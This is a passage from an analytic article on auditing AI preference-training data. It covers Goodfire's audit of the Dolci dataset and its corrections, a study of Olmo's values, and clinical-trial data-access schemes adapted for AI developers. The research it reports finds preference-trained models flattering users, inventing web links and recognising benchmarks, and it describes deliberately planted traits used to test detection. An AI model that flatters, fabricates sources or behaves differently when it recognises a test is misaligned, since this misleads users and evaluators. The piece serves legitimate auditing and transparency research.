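Preference training lowered all four models' safety scores, by 4 to 14 points. Tülu 3's score fell most, and it trained on a different preference dataset, so the problem was not limited to Dolci. But all four models also improved on reasoning tests and answered more harmless requests, so some of the caution they lost had been excessive.

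### Two ways to correct the training

Goodfire's simpler correction was to remove the pairs that seemed to cause the problem. The researchers used the model's internal activity to score how much each answer resembled a refusal. They then dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's score most exceeded the chosen answer's (about 13,000 pairs in Dolci) and trained the models again.

After this change to the data, safety scores returned to roughly their earlier level or rose above it, and the models still answered more harmless requests than they had before preference training. Their reasoning scores stayed within about one percentage point of those from ordinary preference training. Because only the data had changed, the experiment is good evidence that those pairs had helped weaken the refusals.

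The second correction, reward shaping, keeps all the pairs but changes how strongly each one affects the model. It adds a term to the DPO loss, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r) + \lambda (s_c - s_r)\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is −2 and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses, so the difference in refusal scores is −1. The extra term is then +2, and at the start of training the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 88% instead of 50%. Because the choice already looks likely, the pair pushes the model towards compliance only about a quarter as strongly as it would without the term. In a pair where the chosen answer refuses, the term is −2 and the push towards refusal is stronger than usual.

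Goodfire describes its corrections as improving safety and performance together, which is true of safety and reasoning scores. But with reward shaping, which gave the highest safety scores, three of the four models refused more harmless requests than they had before preference training.

For the two smaller models, the table shows the best result from several settings, so it somewhat overstates how well the corrections work. Goodfire tried only one setting of each correction on Olmo 3.1 32B, and both corrections still raised the model's safety score above its starting level.

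### Habits that survived correction

The search by type of prompt found stranger lessons. In some physics pairs, the chosen answer flattered the user. When one user complained that online answers never really explained what a photon is, the chosen answer called this concern "profoundly valid". In other pairs, on sensitive topics, the chosen answer was full of links to sources. A third group of prompts requested fan fiction in which characters bathe in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. In these pairs, the story was chosen over a refusal. Ai2 is unlikely to have wanted this. The larger model was probably just more willing to write the story.

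Goodfire trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and tested each habit with 100 prompts. Lower figures are better.

| Habit | Before preference training | After | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links, total | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions, average rating | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Recognising a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Features of the pond stories, average rating | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

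Only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. Goodfire removed 9,732 pairs to achieve it, but the model still invented almost ten times as many links as it had before preference training. Removing the group of pond stories had no benefit.

Goodfire found a possible reason in the sample answers from the previous stage of training, which contained a much larger group of pond stories. The model may have learned the habit from those stories, and other preference pairs that rewarded creative writing may have strengthened it. An auditor with only the preference pairs would have missed this possible source.

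These cases still support publishing the pairs, because the researchers learned what to test for by reading the data. A broad set of flattery tests showed little change after training, so the flattery about physics would probably have gone unnoticed. Without the data, researchers would also have been unlikely to think of testing for stories about dead fish.

Goodfire also planted traits to test its corrections. It altered about 5% of the sample answers and preference pairs so that the model would, for example, keep mentioning goblins. The model then mentioned them in about half of its answers, and most of the corrections greatly reduced the mentions. This was an easier case because there were far more planted pairs than pond stories, and the researchers knew exactly which trait to remove. Goodfire says its search can also find the goblins. The company is building the method into a product,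 so it has a financial interest in these results.

### Olmo's values at each stage of training

In July 2026, another team published a study of how the values of Olmo 3 7B changed during training. Their test had 43,960 questions, each setting two values against each other without naming them. The full list had 265 values, including trauma responsiveness and luxury.

For each question, an AI model wrote 14 sample answers, seven for each value, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. A judge model compared Olmo's answer with these samples to decide which value the answer favoured more. The team then used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn all these decisions into a score for each value.

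Olmo's values changed most when it trained on sample assistant answers and then on preference pairs. The sample answers, some of which were meant to teach safety, made the model more cautious. Preference training partly reversed that change, weakening values such as age-appropriateness and strengthening values less concerned with safety. The last stage, reinforcement learning, had little effect, perhaps because it used only tasks with answers that a computer can check.

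Goodfire had used different tests and found the same loss of caution after preference training. The agreement makes it less likely that either result came from a flawed method.

### Why the data did not reliably predict the values

The July team also tried to predict the changes from the training data. For each value, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated answers favouring the value from answers opposing it. They measured how far each chosen answer lay from the rejected one along that direction and averaged the result over the dataset. They then ranked all 265 values by these averages and compared the ranking with the measured changes. They also tried two other ways of representing the data.

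The predictions were usually better than chance, but the team called its results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspected that its methods were too simple. One problem was that many values rose or fell together, depending on how closely they were linked to refusing requests. Someone who guessed only that a model would refuse less could predict much of the ranking. A method could therefore appear to predict changes in 265 values when it had predicted only one broad change.

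The team rewrote the test questions to make refusals less likely. Values linked to safety still tended to change together, so it remained unclear what the method was predicting.

The effect of preference data also depends on the model being trained, as a failed prediction on Anthropic's old data showed. HH-RLHF includes a set of pairs meant to teach harmlessness, in which the chosen answers were generally safer than the rejected ones. The method predicted that training on these pairs would make Olmo safer, but Olmo became less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. If Olmo's own answers rated eight out of ten for safety, for example, the chosen answers might rate three and the rejected ones two. An outsider who read the pairs without knowing the model would have wrongly expected training to make it safer.

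This problem should be smaller when a developer collects judgments on its own model's latest answers, as many do. But to check whether a developer did this, outsiders would need to know which model wrote the answers and which model was trained on the judgments.

The method also ranked the values but didn't show how much they would change. In one experiment, the team trained Olmo on 16,000 Dolci pairs, then repeated the training with every label reversed. The differences between the answers were the same size in both cases, but the reversed labels changed the model's values more, and more predictably. Making a cautious model more cautious was apparently easier than undoing what it had learned.

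The predictions stayed about the same when the team used only 1% of a dataset. Developers who want to limit disclosure might therefore be able to reveal a dataset's general leaning by publishing a random sample, but this would not reveal rare lessons. A 1% sample of Dolci has about 2,600 pairs, so it would contain only two or three from a group that makes up 0.1% of the data.

### What auditors have to infer

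When Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed Study 329 to see whether paroxetine had worked, they could compare their result with the published one. A preference dataset has no such result to check. An auditor can count what the labels favoured but has to infer how they affected a model. The only direct test of that inference is to train a model with and without the suspect pairs.

That test requires more than the pairs. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire needed four things that Ai2 had published: the individual pairs, copies of the model from different stages of training, the training recipes and a standard set of tests. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, said this meant the team did not have to guess which part of the process had caused an effect.

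| Question | What outsiders need |
|---|---|
| Which features did raters reward? | Pairs with their labels |
| Do raters disagree? | A code for each rater as well |
| What did preference training change? | The model before and after that stage |
| Which pairs caused the change? | The pairs, the earlier model and the training recipe |
| Did the habit begin at an earlier stage? | The sample answers too |

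If a commercial developer published only its preference pairs, outsiders could answer the first question and perhaps the second. They could also train an open model on the pairs, as Goodfire did with Llama, but the effect on the developer's own model might differ. If the developer did not want to release an early version of its model, it could run the retraining itself at an auditor's request.

### Who gets audited, and what happens next

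All of these audits used voluntarily published data. Olmo and Tülu are research models built to be open, and HH-RLHF predates the first version of Claude. The audits therefore cannot show how common such problems are in the private data behind today's leading assistants. Private datasets may have fewer problems, because large developers can afford more checking, or they may have more, because no outsider has examined them.

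Voluntary disclosure also puts open developers at a disadvantage. Ai2's pond stories became public because Ai2 published its data, while a competitor with equally odd pairs in a private dataset would have avoided the embarrassment. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

Ai2 presented Goodfire's findings as an example of what openness makes possible, but its article did not mention any change to Dolci. The other audits don't report any corrections by developers either. The clearest correction came from inside a company, when Anthropic changed the training of Claude Opus 4.8 after finding that a dataset had made its predecessor more dishonest. But because Dolci is published, anyone who trains a model on it can remove the pairs that weaken refusals, as Goodfire did, without waiting for Ai2.

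## Controlled access as an alternative to publication

Goodfire could audit Dolci without asking for permission because Ai2 had published it. Drug companies rarely publish individual participant data. Instead, they offer controlled access, releasing the data to approved users under conditions. AI developers could do the same with preference pairs that contain private conversations or would help a competitor. How much outsiders could find out would depend on who approves them and what they have to sign.

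### From proposal to publication

A researcher who wants trial data first submits a written proposal. According to Ross and colleagues, who include employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, Yale's YODA project asks for the question, the methods, the main outcome, a statistical plan, the team's conflicts of interest and a publication timetable. YODA posts approved proposals online, so readers can later compare the published article with the plan. Outside researchers therefore make the same kind of public commitment that registration requires of companies.

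Reviewers check that a proposal's purpose is clear, that the work would add to knowledge and that the data can answer the question. They asked for changes to 36 of YODA's first 100 proposals.

The researcher's institution then signs a data use agreement. YODA's agreement lasts a year and can be renewed. It forbids researchers to identify patients, pass on the data or use the data outside the approved project. It also bars use in lawsuits or for commercial purposes. According to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026), the lead researcher must belong to an institution that can oversee research, so a freelance journalist would have to find such an institution willing to sign.

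Researchers analyze the data in a secure workspace, a remote computer that holds it along with some statistical software. They can download their analyses but not the data (Future of Privacy Forum, 2023). Ross and colleagues report that these workspaces are expensive and hard to learn, and that the software sometimes closed and lost people's work. Some researchers could not upload data from other trials and had to combine summary figures instead. Three of the first 100 requests ended because the researchers needed to download the data.

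YODA had instead sent Medtronic's data to researchers, who had to prove that they had destroyed the files afterwards. This was cheaper and more flexible, but it made leaks more likely. Ross and colleagues had heard of no leaks under either system.

Researchers also have to report what they find. YODA requires them to present their results in a journal or at a scientific meeting before discussing them elsewhere, and it posts a summary even if they never finish. Under the data use agreement from Vivli (2025), researchers must report results within a year of completing the analysis, and anyone who doesn't comply loses access to further data.

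A workspace for preference data would need stricter limits on what researchers can take out than one for clinical trial data. A table of trial results reveals little about any patient. But the best test of preference data is to train a model on them, and a reward model trained on all the pairs would contain much of what a competitor wants. Researchers could take out measurements and a few quoted examples, but probably not trained models. Inside the workspace, they would need computing power and a copy of the developer's model from before preference training.

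### Who decides on a request

YODA requires full authority to decide who receives the data. In the procedure Ross and colleagues describe, its reviewers don't see who is applying or who is funding the work. The company also receives the request without names. It checks whether the data exist and are ready, and whether it is already doing a similar analysis, but it cannot refuse the request.

Vivli leaves more of the choice to each company. Its *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) sets up a panel of a chair and three members, who have 30 days to review a proposal. Companies cannot overturn the panel's decision, but they can choose not to use the panel, and some that do use it may still decline requests that don't meet their own criteria.

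| | YODA | Vivli, with its panel | Vivli, without its panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | YODA | The panel | Reviewers under a model the company approves |
| Do reviewers know who is asking? | No | Yes | Depends on the company |
| Can the company refuse? | No | Some can, under their own criteria | Depends on the model |

Vivli's panel has to know who is requesting data because it judges the team's qualifications and conflicts of interest. Knowing this can keep out incompetent or biased researchers, but it could also count against a well-known critic. YODA's blind review avoids this problem, though its reviewers can't take the applicant's record into account.

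Who reviews a request matters most when the applicant wants to check the original results. Pfizer, for example, itself decided to refuse the request that Siebert and colleagues submitted through Vivli. ClinicalStudyDataRequest gives reasons for refusals but has no appeal process, according to its page *Review of Requests*.

Even under independent review, companies influence which data are available. By August 2018, researchers had asked YODA about 207 Johnson & Johnson trials missing from its list, and 83 of them were unavailable. Of these, 26 were still running or had finished less than 18 months earlier, 25 fell outside the sharing policy, 17 involved products awaiting approval, and 11 lacked a partner company's agreement. These reasons are mostly sensible, but a developer with similar rules could withhold its current preference data without refusing any individual request.

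### Delays and conditions

Geifman, Bollyky and colleagues (2015), in *Opening clinical trial data*, described their four requests to ClinicalStudyDataRequest as "time consuming and demotivating". They had to keep supplying more information, such as the statistician's CV. More than five months after the first submission, they had no data. Two requests were waiting for an agreement, one had been denied and needed resubmission, and one was waiting for access.

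Another platform, Project Data Sphere, provided data within days. But it held data only on patients who had received a placebo or comparison treatment, so nobody could use it to check whether a drug worked.

Researchers still face long waits. Siebert and colleagues waited a median of 253 days, which they attribute partly to legal review on their own side. YODA now aims to decide within 30 days and deliver the data within 30 days of receiving a signed agreement. In the data statement of *Autogene cevumeran with or without atezolizumab in advanced solid tumors*, a report on a cancer vaccine trial, Roche tells researchers to expect "a few months" on Vivli.

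Some access conditions could discourage critics in particular. Vivli's agreement requires researchers to send Vivli a manuscript at least 30 days before they submit it to a journal, and Vivli passes it to the companies whose data they used. Researchers can ignore a company's comments on accuracy, but they must delete its confidential information if the company asks. The agreement's examples of confidential information include trial protocols and reports. A team that found a company had departed from an unpublished protocol might therefore be unable to quote the protocol. A similar clause for preference data could let researchers report that raters rewarded flattery but not quote the guideline the raters were following.

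The researchers' institution also agrees to cover losses caused by its breaking the agreement, which may worry a cautious university. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* notes that sponsors may limit new analyses to the condition the original trial studied.

Data-sharing platforms deny few requests, but this is weak evidence that their access conditions are harmless, because nobody counts the people who never apply. Still, the conditions don't block all criticism. The reanalysis that cast doubt on the TORCH lung trial used data from one of these platforms.

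### Reading on screen or downloading

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) faced a simpler version of this choice with clinical study reports. Its draft *Terms of Use* (May 2014) would have let people read the reports only on screen and barred them from saving, printing or photographing pages.

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman concerned about change of policy at Medicines Agency* (2014) warned that the agency's plan could undermine the public's right of access to documents. Letting researchers view the data only on screen would also have made serious analysis very slow, as the team that reanalysed Study 329 found when it had to read patients' forms that way.

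According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), its board discussed amendments in June 2014 that would allow users to download, save and print reports for non-commercial research. The final policy has two levels of access. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen. To download them, users must also give their name, date of birth, passport or identity card number and an address in the EU, though they can use someone else in the EU as an intermediary (European Medicines Agency, 2019).

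Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, had "serious concerns" about the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) terms of use. The policy lets drug companies enforce those terms directly against users, so a company could sue a researcher who had criticised its trial. But EMA doesn't ask users for a proposal or judge their reasons, so neither it nor the companies can choose who reads the data. AI developers could publish annotator guidelines on similar terms and still have some way to trace a reader who misused them.

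### Four routes for preference data

The table compares four ways to let outsiders check preference data, with two versions of an audit.

| Route | What the checker can examine | Who chooses the checker | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator under the EU AI Act | Technical documentation, and more on request | The law | What the regulator decides to publish |
| Auditor the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows, possibly everything | The developer | Often only a summary |
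| Auditor an agency assigns | Whatever the law requires | The agency | The full report, if the law requires it |
| Vetted researchers | Data needed for an approved question | Researchers apply and an authority approves them | The published findings |
| Guidelines and a random sample of pairs | Only what the developer publishes | Nobody, since anyone can look | The guidelines and the sample |

Developers could give regulators access to preference data instead of publishing it. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation on the type and origin of their training data, how they selected it and how many data points it contains. The AI Office can request this documentation and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A developer can't choose a friendlier regulator. But officials must protect trade secrets, so the public might learn little. The FDA's reviewers, for example,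 knew about unfavourable antidepressant trials that doctors could not find in the journals.

An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could see the preference pairs, the reward model and the training code together. That access would help the auditor check the developer's claims. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues note that outsiders rarely have enough access to check the figures social media companies publish about themselves. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Medtronic's review of its bone-growth protein avoided this problem because Yale picked the review teams. An agency could likewise assign auditors and bill the developer.

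Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain unpublished data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before the act, such research depended on platforms' voluntary initiatives, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Now each member state has an independent Digital Services Coordinator that assesses applications and acts as an intermediary between researchers and companies. Lawmakers would need to pass a similar rule for AI developers.

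Applicants must belong to an independent scientific institution and have no commercial ties, according to the Polish regulator UKE's *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data*. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but the coordinator decides. *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) adds that platforms must publish information to help researchers make requests. For preference data, this information could be a list of datasets.

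Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) to study "systemic risks" such as illegal content and harm to mental health or children, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). The European Commission and the Digital Services Coordinators later met the platforms to support the first requests, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*.

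Under Article 40, an independent authority rather than the company decides who gets access, but applicants must know what they are looking for. Goodfire found Dolci's pond stories by searching without a particular suspicion, and would have struggled to describe them in a proposal. If a developer publishes a sample, people can browse it without first saying what they expect to find.

### What a random sample would catch

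Suppose that 0.1% of a developer's pairs reward flattery in answers to medical questions. A pair picked at random has a 99.9% chance of not being one of them, so the chance that a sample of $n$ pairs contains at least one is

$$P = 1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

For 1,000 pairs this is about 63%, and for 5,000 about 99%. Rarer patterns need much larger samples.

| Share of pairs with the pattern | Chance that 1,000 pairs include one | Chance that 5,000 pairs include one |
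|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 39% |

Readers still have to recognise a flattering pair when they see one. If they recognise only half of them, the chance of finding at least one among 5,000 pairs falls from 99% to 92%, and among 1,000 pairs from 63% to 39%.

A single instance doesn't show how common the pattern is. If a sample of 1,000 pairs contains one flattering pair, the 95% confidence interval for the full dataset of 200,000 is about five to 1,100 such pairs.

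A sample of preference pairs reveals little about their effect on the model, which also depends on the other pairs in the dataset and on how the model behaved before training on them, as HH-RLHF's unexpected effect on Olmo showed. A sample could show which pairs to suspect, but an auditor or vetted researcher would need the full dataset to retrain the model without those pairs.

The public must also be able to trust that the sample is random. A developer could remove all the embarrassing pairs before drawing it, or draw several samples and publish the most flattering, which readers couldn't distinguish from a random one. If a pattern appears in 0.1% of pairs, 37% of samples of 1,000 pairs won't contain it, so a developer would need fewer than three draws on average to get a sample without it. For samples of 5,000, it would need about 150 draws, which a computer can make in seconds.

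An agency could prevent most of this by drawing the sample itself. Alternatively, the developer could number every pair and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A public lottery would then determine which pairs to release. If one of those pairs were too private or dangerous to publish, the developer would list it as withheld and not replace it. The fingerprint would show that the developer had not changed the dataset after the draw, but not that the dataset was complete or that the developer had trained on it. To check those things, an auditor would have to compare the dataset with the training records.

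### Letting companies pick their critics

Critics of controlled access argue that it lets a company choose who examines it. A developer could approve friendly academics, turn down hostile ones and cite the scheme as proof of openness. It might also avoid criticism without refusing anyone, because researchers who depend on it for their next dataset have a reason to soften their conclusions, and those who expect a long fight for access may study something else.

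Supporters can reply that controlled access lets outsiders see data that no developer would ever publish, such as thumbs-up ratings from private ChatGPT conversations or rejected answers about biological weapons. Similarly, GlaxoSmithKline never put the patients' forms from Study 329 on its website, but it eventually let its critics read them.

That reply justifies controlled access, but not letting the developer control it. A law could give decisions about access to an independent body, hide applicants' names from the developer, require published reasons for every refusal and allow appeals. It could also let the developer delete only private details, hazardous content and genuine trade secrets from a manuscript.

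A public sample would let everyone else check the findings of those approved to see the full data. If an auditor reported that 0.02% of pairs rewarded flattery, a random sample of 5,000 pairs should contain about one such pair. If readers found 12, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and they could ask the auditor how it had counted.
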